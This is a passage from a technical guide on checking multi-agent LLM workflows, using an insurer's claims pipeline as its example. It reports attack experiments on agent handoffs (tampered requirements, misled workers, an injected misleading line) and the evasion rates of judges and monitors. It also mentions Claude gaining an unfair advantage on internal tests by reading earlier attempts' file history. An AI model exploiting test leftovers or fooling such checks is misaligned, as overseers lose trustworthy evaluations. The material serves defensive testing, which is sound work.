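The system caught errors much like the insurer's. In one health insurance scenario, the agents forwarded a payout of EUR 1,310 when the contract allowed EUR 810, and a rule halted the claim before payment. In an online shop, the same product had three different prices on three marketplaces. Another agent in the shop repeatedly counted revenue twice, an error that nobody had planted. The software detected it, but the rule only issued a warning, so the wrong figure went through.

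### The correction

The original version of the study reported better scores in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that the scoring was wrong because it counted halts on good work as successes. In three workflows, it gave full marks to any run that halted early, and in two others, it accepted any serious finding as proof of an error.

Elina rescored the saved runs and read all 94 halts by hand. In 45 cases, the software had stopped the planted error, and in 13 it had stopped an error nobody had planted. One halt was a legitimate request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

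| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Score change, attributable halts only | Score change, other halts count as failures | Change in model cost, attributable halts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales and invoicing | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% | −47% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% | −21% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% | −1% |
| Business process analysis | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% | about 0% |
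| Online shop agency | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% | −17% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% | −53% |

The attributable figures compare runs of the same scenario with and without intervention. They leave out pairs in which the software halted the work and the scoring code could not tie the halt to a verified error. On this measure, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and were flat in software development. But this exclusion removes many of the cases in which the system did badly. In hospital triage, only 9 of 25 pairs remained.

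If those halts count as failed work, the runs with intervention did worse than the runs without it in four of the six workflows. Counting them that way may be too harsh, since a person could still finish a claim that the software stopped by mistake. The attributable figures are generous in another way, because a halt on a real error gets full credit even though the customer hasn't received anything yet. Elina has withdrawn the claim that intervention improves every workflow. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the software can keep an error from reaching the next agent when the contract is right and the error breaks one of its rules.

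### Four faults behind the false alarms

The agents had done nothing wrong in any of the 35 false alarms in *Maat*. All of them came from four faults in the checking software:

- **Leftover circuit-breaker state (22 halts).** The breaker remembered failures from earlier trials, so the software switched to its strictest checks. These required a source for each value, but the software looked for it in only one place and overlooked sources that the agents had given elsewhere.
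- **Empty answers (8 halts).** The software treated a correct empty answer, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing work.
- **Correct refusals (4 halts).** Agents rightly refused a claim and set the payout to EUR 0, but the software expected the amount for a valid claim.
- **Misread numbers (1 halt).** The software read the number of transactions in each country as a tax rate.

The third fault would be easy to repeat. If a customer of the hypothetical insurer claims EUR 150, which is less than the EUR 200 deductible, the correct payout is zero. But the formula in R04 gives (150 − 200) × 0.8 = −EUR 40, and R01 requires a payout of at least one cent. No message can satisfy both rules, so the repair will fail and every such claim will go to a manager. The contract needs a separate outcome for claims with nothing to pay.

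Elina has fixed the faults but tested the fixes only by replaying saved outputs. A new live run is still pending. The results also come from a single, relatively small model.

### What false alarms cost and when halting saves money

False alarms stopped 35 of the 174 *Maat* runs with intervention, or one in five. At least a third of the runs contained a real error. When real errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the halts.

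Suppose the insurer handles 2,000 claims, of which 40 have a wrong payout. A check catches 36 of these but also stops 5% of the 1,960 correct claims, or 98, so 73% of its 134 halts are false alarms. If a manager reviews every halt at EUR 20 each, the reviews cost EUR 2,680. If every wrong payout is EUR 40 too low, the reviews correct EUR 1,440 of underpayments. The insurer still owes its customers that money, but it would do better to improve the check or try one cheap repair before involving a manager. If the errors were larger, the reviews could easily correct more money than they cost.

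Halting saves model costs only by skipping the agents that would have worked next, so it saves most when errors are common and the software finds them early in a long chain. In the *Maat* workflows, attributable halts cut model costs by about half in health insurance and sales, and by almost nothing in software development and process analysis. The original study reported a 49% saving in hospital triage, but the corrected figure is 21%, and much of the difference came from stopping correct work. In the insurer's workflow, a halt before payment skips only one agent, so the reason to halt there is to prevent a wrong transfer.

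### When a check stays silent

A check that finds nothing may not have done its job. *Maat* lists five possible reasons, which apply to R04 as follows:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The test never created the error | No test claim has a wrong payout |
| Another check stopped the work first | R03 returned the claim because of a misread figure |
| The agent corrected itself | The assessment agent noticed its mistake before the handoff |
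| The rule is misconfigured | R04 reads the deductible from last year's policy |
| The work is correct | The payout is EUR 800 |

Only the last reason means the work was right from the start. Before relying on R04, the insurer's engineers can test it with a message that has the EUR 760 payout but is correct in every other field. If R04 doesn't reject the message, the rule is broken.

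## Who checks the contract: code, model judges and signatures

The insurer can test R04 with a single message because the rule is code. Other clauses depend on what a text means, so a person or a model judge has to check them. A digital signature can protect a message in transit between agents, but it can't replace either kind of check.

### Which rules code can settle

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) sorts rules by whether a fixed procedure can settle them without interpretation. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. Using a model judge to check the deadline wastes a model call, but leaving materiality to code is worse, because a program that only looks for a mention of a conflict will pass disclosures that nobody has assessed.

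Rhodes had four models sort rules in this way. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on rules from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, agreement between pairs of models was only 0.20 to 0.50 on Cohen's kappa. On 73 rules for a working credit agent, all four tended to classify rules as checkable by code when they needed judgement. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the rules that needed judgement, and a newer reasoning model on 92%, although these rates rest on just 24 rules. Even among the credit rules that all four models classified as checkable by code, 17% were misclassified. A person can sort the rules in a contract that has only seven.

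Rhodes accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent being checked cannot write. One rule, for example, forbade the credit agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The field's name makes the rule look easy to check, but the agent writes the field, so code that reads it would only confirm the agent's own account. Under the same condition, the insurer's rule R05 can be checked only if the assessment and payment agents cannot close a blocker in the claim file.

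Code can also apply a bad rule consistently, as the false alarms in *Maat* showed. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on a system that checks agents' tool calls, therefore recommends testing rules with independently written scenarios.

### How often model judges are wrong

Code usually does better than a model judge when it has access to the relevant data. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer programs, code matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model judge matched it on 95. The code read the exact state of the application, while the judge worked from the log and screenshots. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with a model judge on 41 of 50 checks of whether a step had achieved its purpose.

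*PROBE* (2026) found a much less reliable judge. Two of the researchers labelled 207 cases under four policies and found 42 violations. The judge flagged 159 cases, of which 121 were false alarms, and missed four violations. If the insurer halted work on every flag from such a judge, about three in four halts would be mistakes. The judge could still help select cases for a person to review.

A more precise rule can greatly reduce these errors. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested fast classifiers that return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, one classifier, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3% of the hazards in actions proposed by coding agents but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples and counterexamples, it detected 98.2% of the hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions.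 The median check took 120 milliseconds, and a thousand requests cost $0.46.

The improvement carried over to new scenarios, where Jev detected 95.6% of hazards and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. But language models wrote and labelled all the test cases. Beno, whose company builds a product of this kind, also did not test how well the classifiers resist attack. Still, adding examples takes little work. The charter's ban on payment orders could list "transfer EUR 800 today" as a violation and "the payout is EUR 800" as permitted.

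A model judge also requires model calls every time it runs. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into code once, before any agent runs. In 250 simulations, the resulting checks made no model calls, while a model judge made 347. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. With a weaker local model as the judge, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the code.

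Code and a model judge can also work in sequence. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses code to label a program's behaviour secure, insecure or uncertain, and sends only the uncertain cases to a judge. It leaves the judge out when training a model, because a mistaken "secure" label would reward unsafe code.

### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact contents of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that it hasn't changed since.

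A valid signature does not show that the message was right. If the assessment agent calculates EUR 760 and its software signs the result, the signature is valid but the customer still loses EUR 40. However, if the message also contained the customer's bank account number and somebody replaced it on the way, the signature check would reveal the change, while the payout formula would not.

### How the signed requirement list works

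In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues combined signatures with checks in code, using invented business requests. For each request, the agents had to choose values for three settings. In a request about IT access, for example, the vendor's remote access had to be off if the security review was on. The requests also contained preferences that conflicted with the requirements, and a withdrawn rule.

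Only the first agent, the orchestrator, read the request. Two worker agents proposed values and a merger agent made the final decision:

1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word and adds a predicate, such as "if `security_review` is 1, then `vendor_vpn` is 0".
2. Code removes any item whose quotation is not in the request or whose predicate is invalid.
3. Code signs the list with a key that no model ever sees.
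4. Code checks the signature on receipt. If it is invalid, the system refuses the task before the workers start.
5. The workers propose values and the merger decides.
6. Code evaluates every predicate on the decision. If one is false, the merger gets a list of the broken requirements and one chance to repair the decision. If the new decision also fails, the system refuses.

The original runs used one secret key both to create and to check signatures. The researchers later replayed all 832 signature checks with separate private and public keys and got the same verdicts.

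### What the check and the signature each contributed

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It consisted of 1,440 complete runs, covering 48 tasks with six forms of handoff under five conditions. In three of the conditions, an attacker changed a requirement in transit, gave a worker false information about it, or did the same to the merger.

An unsafe decision is one that the system accepts although it violates a requirement. Under attack, the share of runs with an unsafe decision was 69.4% with structured handoffs and 9.0% with signed lists. The structured handoff was a list of requirements in JSON that nobody checked, so the difference combines the effects of checking and signing. The other forms help to separate them:

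| Handoff | No attacker | Changed in transit | Worker misled | Merger misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured JSON, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured JSON, model judge | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

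The signature helped only against changes in transit. Without it, the code usually enforced the attacker's version of the requirement. The 0% with the signature follows from the design, because an altered list fails the signature check. The system refused nearly all of these tasks and completed none correctly.

In the other conditions, the benefit came from checking, which mostly led the system to refuse bad decisions rather than make better ones. Without an attacker, structured handoffs and signed lists each led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs. With signed lists, the system refused to decide in another 39.6%.

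The researchers also compared code with a judge directly by having the judge assess the merger's first decisions in the signed-list runs, without influencing the outcome. Both received the same information. In runs where a worker or the merger had been misled, 61 first decisions violated a requirement. Code caught 48 of them (78.7%) and the judge caught 36 (59.0%). On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the judge's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's. The judge had one fixed prompt, and a better prompt or a stronger model might narrow the gap. The two larger models in the study made too few wrong decisions to test this.

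Making the judge's verdict binding increased token use by 51% compared with structured handoffs. Signed lists increased it by 25%, but that figure includes the tokens used by an extra judge that a working system would not need.

The code's misses came from errors in the lists. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, there were no unsafe decisions in any condition, and the share of correct decisions rose to 60.4% when there was no attacker.

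### Where signed lists did worse

The results were less favourable with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, which rarely broke requirements given in plain JSON. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision.

| Model | JSON, no attacker | Signed list, no attacker | Signed list, corrupted before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
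| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Without an attacker, signed lists led to slightly more unsafe decisions in both models. The difference was three runs out of 36 for each model, and the researchers did not test it for significance. An increase is still plausible, because a list adds little when a model would have followed the requirements anyway, while code enforces any mistake in the list.

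With gpt-oss-20b, signed lists also lowered the share of correct decisions by 28.7 percentage points across all conditions. In 8 of 36 tasks, the orchestrator produced no usable list, because either code rejected every item or the software could not read the output. Some of this loss therefore came from formatting problems, which better engineering might fix.

The last column shows the results when an attacker added one misleading line to the text the orchestrator read. Every unsafe decision in these runs came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. Checking for exact quotations helped little, because the code looked for them in text that included the misleading line.

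### Checking the list before signing it

Chen and colleagues propose eight checks between extracting the requirements and signing them. They implemented six in code:

- Each item must quote its source.
- The quotation must come from the user's own text, not from forwarded material.
- An item counts as mandatory only if its source contains a word such as "must" or "only".
- Every sentence that states an obligation must have a matching item.
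- A conditional rule must keep all the settings it refers to.
- If any check fails, the software refuses to sign and names the failed check.

The other two would have a person confirm requirements that authorise irreversible actions, and keep a record so others can repeat the checks. The researchers did not test either.

Applying the six checks to the recorded runs, which required no new model calls, reduced unsafe decisions caused by the added line to zero in all three models. All 76 cases caught failed the completeness check, which looks for obligations without a matching item. Separating the user's text from forwarded material made no difference.

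The checks also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model:

| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Would have been unsafe | Would have failed anyway | Would have been correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 34 refusals stopped a task that would have ended correctly, so the refusal rates overstate the harm. The checks' success against attacks is probably overstated too, because some of the words they look for came from the attacks themselves. A differently worded attack might get through.

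The insurer can avoid much of this risk because most of its rules are the same for every claim. A person can write and review R04 once, so no agent has to extract it from each new request. Extraction remains a risk for facts that differ between claims, such as a special condition in one customer's policy.

### Comparing copies of a message

Signatures require someone to issue, store and replace keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for agents that communicate through outside services. These services may decrypt a message before passing it on, so an encrypted connection does not stop them from changing it.

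MIRROR sends the same message over several routes. With five routes, three carry the full message and two carry only its digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes give the same digest. An attacker who controls two routes cannot get a changed message accepted or block the original.

The guarantee depends on the routes being independent. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider. If three providers split the five routes two, two and one, the system can withstand an attack on any one of them. In the experiments, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes, but this follows from the majority rule. All the test routes shared one underlying system, so the experiments did not show whether real routes fail independently.

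A model judge stopped nearly all the attacks in tests with two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, but it blocked between 10.2% and 44.2% of them in CAMEL, depending on the task. In a separate test with MetaGPT, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system, while MIRROR used no extra tokens. The increase depends on the set-up, and the judge in *Signed but Not Safe* raised token use by only about half.

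MIRROR does not check the meaning of a message. The receiver would accept a payout of EUR 760 that arrived unchanged on all five routes, even if the amount was wrong. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever an organisation already manages keys, because a signature can reveal a change even when a message travels by a single route.

### What agent protocols sign

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different organisations find and call one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its abilities and gives the address for requests. An attacker could copy a trusted card and change only the address. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies exactly how to sign a card (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The software first puts the card's data into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same result when the signature is checked.

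AG2's *Card Signing* says that signing and checking a card are both optional in the AG2 framework. A client that finds a valid signature must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) adds that nothing inherently ties the card's description to the software that is running.

A signed card also does not protect the work that agents exchange. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A has no integrity fields for messages or their results. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a signed message envelope with an expiry date. The envelope would give the receiver lasting evidence of what the other agent asserted, although the assertion could still be false.

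### Choosing a checker for each clause

The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Clause | Suitable checker | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fields, version, payout formula, annual limit and expiry (R01, R02, R04, R06, R07) | Code | A person has reviewed and tested each rule |
| Figures match their sources (R03) | Code for database records; a model or person for handwritten forms | The software retrieves the source itself |
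| No open blocker (R05) | Code | The agents that want to proceed cannot close the blocker |
| A rejection letter applies the right policy clause | Model judge, then a claims manager | The judge has examples and counterexamples |
| A special condition from the policy is in the claim record | Model for extraction, then code for completeness and a person for confirmation | The person sees the original wording |
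| The message is unchanged since it left the assessment agent | Signature | Code also checks the contents |

All three of the insurer's agents run in its own software, so signing their messages is less urgent than checking the payout. If the insurer rented its assessment agent from another company and received the results through an outside service, it would need both the signature and R04, because the signature would be valid whether the payout was EUR 760 or EUR 800.

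## Building a fixed-input regression harness

Any part of the insurer's system, including the checks, can change after its engineers have tested it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its coding agent's instructions in April 2026, which limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing and the usual evaluations had shown no decline before the release. The company removed the line four days after the release because one test in a broader set of evaluations had shown a 3% drop.

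A regression harness can find such a drop only if its cases include the kind of work that got worse. Building and using one takes seven steps:

1. Choose the cases.
2. Freeze the inputs, the tool replies and the starting state.
3. Pin the versions of everything that could affect the result.
4. Run the cases.
5. Score the results.
6. Compare them with the baseline.
7. Pass the change, block it or investigate.

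### Choosing the cases

In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. It also recommends testing both when an agent should do something and when it shouldn't. If every test question requires a web search, for example, engineers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

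The insurer could start with cases like these:

| Case | Why include it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of EUR 1,200, deductible of EUR 200, 80% reimbursement | Normal work | Pay EUR 800 |
| The same claim under a policy with no deductible | Normal work | Pay EUR 960 |
| The same claim, but the deductible lookup fails | Past failure | Report the missing figure and pay nothing yet |
| Claim of EUR 150 with a deductible of EUR 200 | Edge case | Close the claim with nothing to pay |
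| Claim of EUR 1,200 without the required invoice | Past failure | Hold the payment |
| Two payouts of EUR 800 under a limit of EUR 1,000 a year | Edge case | Pay one and hold the other |

The harness needs both the policy with no deductible and the failed lookup, because an agent could pass the first alone by always trusting a zero and the second alone by never trusting one.

A person should work out each expected result from the policy instead of copying the system's current answer. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The company also suggests keeping a correct solution for each case and checking that it passes, because a failure points to a mistake in the scoring.

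### Freezing the inputs, tool replies and starting state

For the insurer, the inputs are the claim form and the policy. The harness also stores what each tool returned, such as the policy database's answer, and replays it in every test. Otherwise, a change in the live database could look like a fault in the agent. The harness can replay the model's own replies too. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use replayed model replies to test the software around a model reproducibly.

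The starting state includes everything that an earlier run could have left behind. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history from previous attempts. Leftovers can also cause false failures. When engineers tested a food-ordering agent, an order left over from one run broke the tests that listed orders in the next. They noticed only because they ran the baseline twice without changing anything and got different results.

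The harness should also test sessions that don't start clean. In March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent became forgetful. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle that long. The insurer's equivalent might be a claim that sat for a week while the customer looked for an invoice.

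Real claims contain personal data, so the insurer should remove names, bank details and health information before storing a case. It also needs a simulated bank, because a test must not send real money.

### Pinning the versions

Each run needs a record of the exact model, prompts, charters, contract, scorer and agent harness settings. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, the model stayed the same, but users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

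The engineers should change only one of these things at a time so they can tell which one caused a difference. If they change the scorer, they should first rescore the old version's saved outputs with it. Otherwise, a stricter scorer would make an unchanged agent look worse.

### Scoring, comparing and deciding

The harness should score what happened rather than what an agent reported. A payment agent may write that it has paid EUR 800, but the simulated bank's records show whether it did. Anthropic also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test designer did not expect. Some steps must still happen in order, though, such as checking the contract before making the payment.

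The comparison with the baseline then leads to one of three decisions:

| What the comparison shows | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every case gives the expected result, and every agent's output is still acceptable | Pass |
| A wrong payment, a forbidden action or a contract rule that no longer rejects bad data | Block |
| More repairs, extra tool calls, a differently worded letter or a lower score from a model judge | Investigate |

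If an investigation shows that the new result is right and the baseline was wrong, a person approves a new baseline. Testing a live model requires several runs per case because its answers vary.

### Three levels of test

The same case can test one agent, one handoff or the whole workflow:

| Level | What the harness freezes | What runs | Fault it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The upstream message and the tool replies | The assessment agent | The agent misapplies a rule |
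| One handoff | The upstream message and the claim file | The contract's rules | A rule accepts bad data or rejects good data |
| Whole workflow | The claim form, the tool replies and the starting state | All three agents and both contracts | The parts work separately but not together |

Suppose the whole workflow pays EUR 760 after an update. The engineers give the assessment agent a saved intake record known to be correct. If the agent still calculates EUR 760, the fault is in the assessment agent. If it calculates EUR 800, they should look at the record the new intake agent delivers. Either way, a wrong payout reached the bank, so they also need to test why rule R04 didn't stop it.

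Tests of a single agent or handoff cost less to run and are easier to interpret, so most cases can run at those levels. Only running the whole workflow shows whether the new agents work together, because the smaller tests use messages recorded from the old upstream agents.

### An ordering agent tested layer by layer

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) applied this idea inside a single deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided the agent's software into layers for tasks such as recognising products, breaking a request into smaller goals, deciding when to escalate, and checking prices and allergens, and gave each layer its own group of tests.

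The tests don't call a language model. They check the ordinary code around it, such as whether the server calculates the right price for a basket. This is like testing the insurer's rule R04 rather than its assessment agent. The baseline had 238 cases, and running 225 of them took 2.39 seconds, while the median live conversation with the agent took 73 seconds. The engineers could therefore run the tests on every change and block any change that lowered a group's pass rate.

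To see whether the tests could locate a fault, the researchers broke one layer at a time:

| Injected fault | Cases for that layer | Change in that layer's pass rate (points) | Change in overall pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject off-topic requests | 11 | −36.4 | −1.7 |
| Ignore signs of the customer's intent | 20 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| Never escalate | 16 | −50.0 | −4.6 |
| Let every suspicious message through | 19 | −63.2 | −5.0 |
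| Stop rewriting unclear requests | 15 | −80.0 | −5.9 |
| Stop breaking requests into goals | 11 | −90.9 | −5.9 |
| Recognise no products | 21 | −95.2 | −26.5 |

The broken layer had the largest drop in five of the seven tests and one of the three largest in all seven. Failing to recognise products affected nine groups of tests because many other layers depend on product names. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 16 cases based on Starbucks's Singapore menu, all seven faults again showed up in the right group.

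Tests written for a layer failed when that layer was broken, as expected. Most of the other groups barely changed, which is more useful because engineers would know where to look.

The evidence from real faults is weaker. The researchers restored two old bugs from the agent's history, and the tests detected neither, because no test case covered the affected behaviour. In another incident, a fix meant to stop unconfirmed orders made the agent ignore about half of the confirmed ones. A model judge's overall score barely changed, and people found the fault by reading the conversations. The layer responsible had no tests. The harness at least reports such a layer as "uncovered" instead of scoring it 100%.

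### How an overall score hides a fault

The overall drops in the ordering experiment are small mostly because the overall pass rate covers every layer's cases. If a fault breaks *k* cases in one layer and no others, the pass rate across all *N* cases falls by *k*/*N*. Letting suspicious messages through broke 12 of that layer's 19 cases, but only 12/238, or 5%, of the whole suite.

Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers could dismiss such a drop as noise. That is a risk with live models, but their own tests always give the same result on the same code. Because the baseline in those tests is 100%, even one failure clearly indicates a fault, and separate scores mainly help engineers locate it.

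Fixes in some cases can completely offset regressions in others, leaving the overall score unchanged. Suppose 90 of the insurer's 100 test claims passed under the old version, and the new version fixes six failures but breaks six claims that used to pass. The overall score is still 90%, but 6 of the 90 claims that used to pass (6.7%) now fail. That percentage is a better measure of regression than the change in the overall score.

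A working contract can also hide a fault. If a new assessment agent starts subtracting the deductible last, R04 may send every wrong payout back to the agent, which may then correct it. Customers still receive the right amount and the final score does not change, but the insurer pays for many more corrections and depends entirely on R04 to catch the errors. The harness should therefore store the first payout as well as the final one.

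### Replaying a failure with one live step

A recorded failure makes a good test case, but engineers have to choose which steps to run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, and can later replay some steps from the record while running the others with new code.

In one of six simulated failures, an agent was supposed to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repaired trading tool blocks orders above a limit. A test that replays every step from the record never runs the tool, so it returns the old unsafe order even after the repair. On all six failures, such a test rejected both the faulty and the repaired code. A test that replayed the original model call but ran the tool live rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code every time.

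The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests with a live tool detected 51 of them, and none of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the changes, mainly because each recording covers only one input. The experiment used simulated models, and the same researchers wrote both the failures and the tests. The results therefore show that the method works in principle, but not how many faults it would find in practice.

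Chronicle returns the recorded replies in order, so the second call to a tool gets the second recorded reply. If a replayed step runs more or fewer times than before, the test stops with an error. The insurer should also compare the new requests with the recorded ones, because a new intake agent that requests the wrong policy would still receive the right one if replies were matched only by order.

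### Letting the downstream agent state its needs

A recorded message becomes outdated when the upstream agent changes. Consumer-driven contract tests address this by checking the real upstream side against requirements the downstream side has written down.

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) introduced the approach for ordinary software. In its example, the maintainers of a product search service want to stop reporting whether an item is in stock, because the lookup uses a lot of resources. Neither of the two programs that call the service uses this field, but both check that the whole message has its original form, so removing the field would break them. If each program checked only the fields it used, the maintainers could remove this one safely.

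At the insurer, the tests would work like this:

1. The payment agent's engineers write down what it needs, such as a payout in whole cents, a currency and a unique payment key.
2. They add example claims and the results they expect.
3. Whenever someone changes the assessment agent, the harness runs it on these claims and checks its messages against the list.
4. If a message lacks something the payment agent needs, the change fails before release.

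arc42, a site about software architecture, points out another benefit: if no list mentions a field, nobody is using it. tianpan.co's *Prompt Contract Testing* (2026), a practitioner's post, applies the approach to agents. In its example, a research agent starts returning a ranked list instead of an object with a `sources` field, and the agent that coordinates the work silently drops half of its inputs.

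These tests cover only the needs written down, so the payment agent's list also has to include the payout formula. Robinson adds that the approach suits a single company or a closed group of services, because both sides must agree on how to exchange their requirements. Microsoft's *Consumer-driven Contract Testing (CDC)* says some tests of the whole system are still necessary.

### Injecting faults

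A harness that replays only good work does not show whether the checks still stop bad work. Engineers can test this with fault injection, deliberately introducing an error and observing what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults such as delays at handoffs and timeouts in tool and model calls, and it marks the affected step in the log.

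Delays and timeouts are easy to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared them with plausible wrong values in 1,920 trials on six 2025-era models. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the wrong value. Instructing them to check every result did not help. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents likewise passed about nine in ten tests with failed tool calls but only about half of those with bad data.

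Kraishan corrupted numbers by 20% to 60%. The insurer's EUR 760 is only 5% below the correct payout, so its agents may be even less likely to notice the error. A harness that injected only timeouts would make the workflow look much safer than it is.

A useful injected error changes as little as possible. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a minimal edit, such as a different quantity. It also tests edits that change only the presentation, to help show whether agents react to the error or just to an unfamiliar message. The harness must confirm that the fault occurred. In Kraishan's study, two kinds of fault took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials because the agent did not always call the affected tool.

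### Metrics for contracts and containment

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a detailed way to score such tests. The software records each step with the agent responsible, its action, the result, the source of the information and any broken contract. From these logs it calculates:

- **Contract compliance.** The share of runs that break at least one contract covering the run, how often each contract fails, and which agent and step broke one first.
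- **Containment.** The share of injected faults that the system detects and responds to within a set number of steps, with a final result that meets every relevant contract.

Suppose the insurer injects 20 wrong payouts. The software detects 19, and 18 of those end in a correct payment or a referral to a claims manager. The containment rate is 18/20, or 90%. This rate applies only to the faults tested, so the insurer should report separate rates for wrong values and timeouts.

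The framework also stores the data needed to repeat a failed run, including the tool replies and the injected faults. To keep the suite small, Paduraru and colleagues suggest choosing the fewest recorded failures that together cover every serious contract violation, plus some normal tasks. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the framework finds more regressions than simpler logging would.

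### A test case for the EUR 760 payout

This case tests the handoff from assessment to payment. A small program replaces the payment agent and records what the agent would have received.

```yaml
case: deductible-subtracted-last
level: handoff from assessment to payment

frozen:
  clock: 2 March 2026, 10:00
  claim: EUR 1,200, invoice attached
  policy: deductible EUR 200, reimbursement 80%
  annual_limit: EUR 1,000, nothing paid so far
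  open_blockers: none

versions:
  contract: 2.0.0
  everything_else: as recorded in the baseline

inject:
  message: first message from the assessment agent
  change: payout_cents from 80000 to 76000
  other_fields: unchanged

expect_after_first_message:
  broken_rules: R04 only
  payment_agent_receives: nothing
  assessment_agent_receives: >
    The broken rule, the rejected amount
    and the formula with its figures

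then_run:
  A:
    second_message: recorded, payout_cents 80000
    expect: All rules pass. The payment agent receives 80000 once.
  B:
    second_message: recorded, payout_cents 76000
    expect: >
      The payment agent receives nothing.
      A claims manager receives the claim.
  C:
    second_message: written by the live assessment agent
    expect: The same result as in A.
```

Runs A and B need no language model, so they can run on every change. Run A would also expose a contract that rejects everything, and run B would expose a missing limit on repairs. Run C tests whether the assessment agent can use the feedback. If the agent delivers EUR 760 again, it has failed the test, but the claim should still go to a manager.

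The expected result names R04 because another rule could also reject the message. If the engineers forgot to freeze the clock, the recorded message would soon expire and R07 would reject it. A test that checked only for "rejected" would then pass even if somebody had deleted R04.

### What recorded tool replies cannot reveal

A recorded reply shows what a tool did when the reply was recorded. Another post by tianpan.co (2026) describes a test suite that kept passing after a supplier changed its tool, because the tests used replies recorded before the change.

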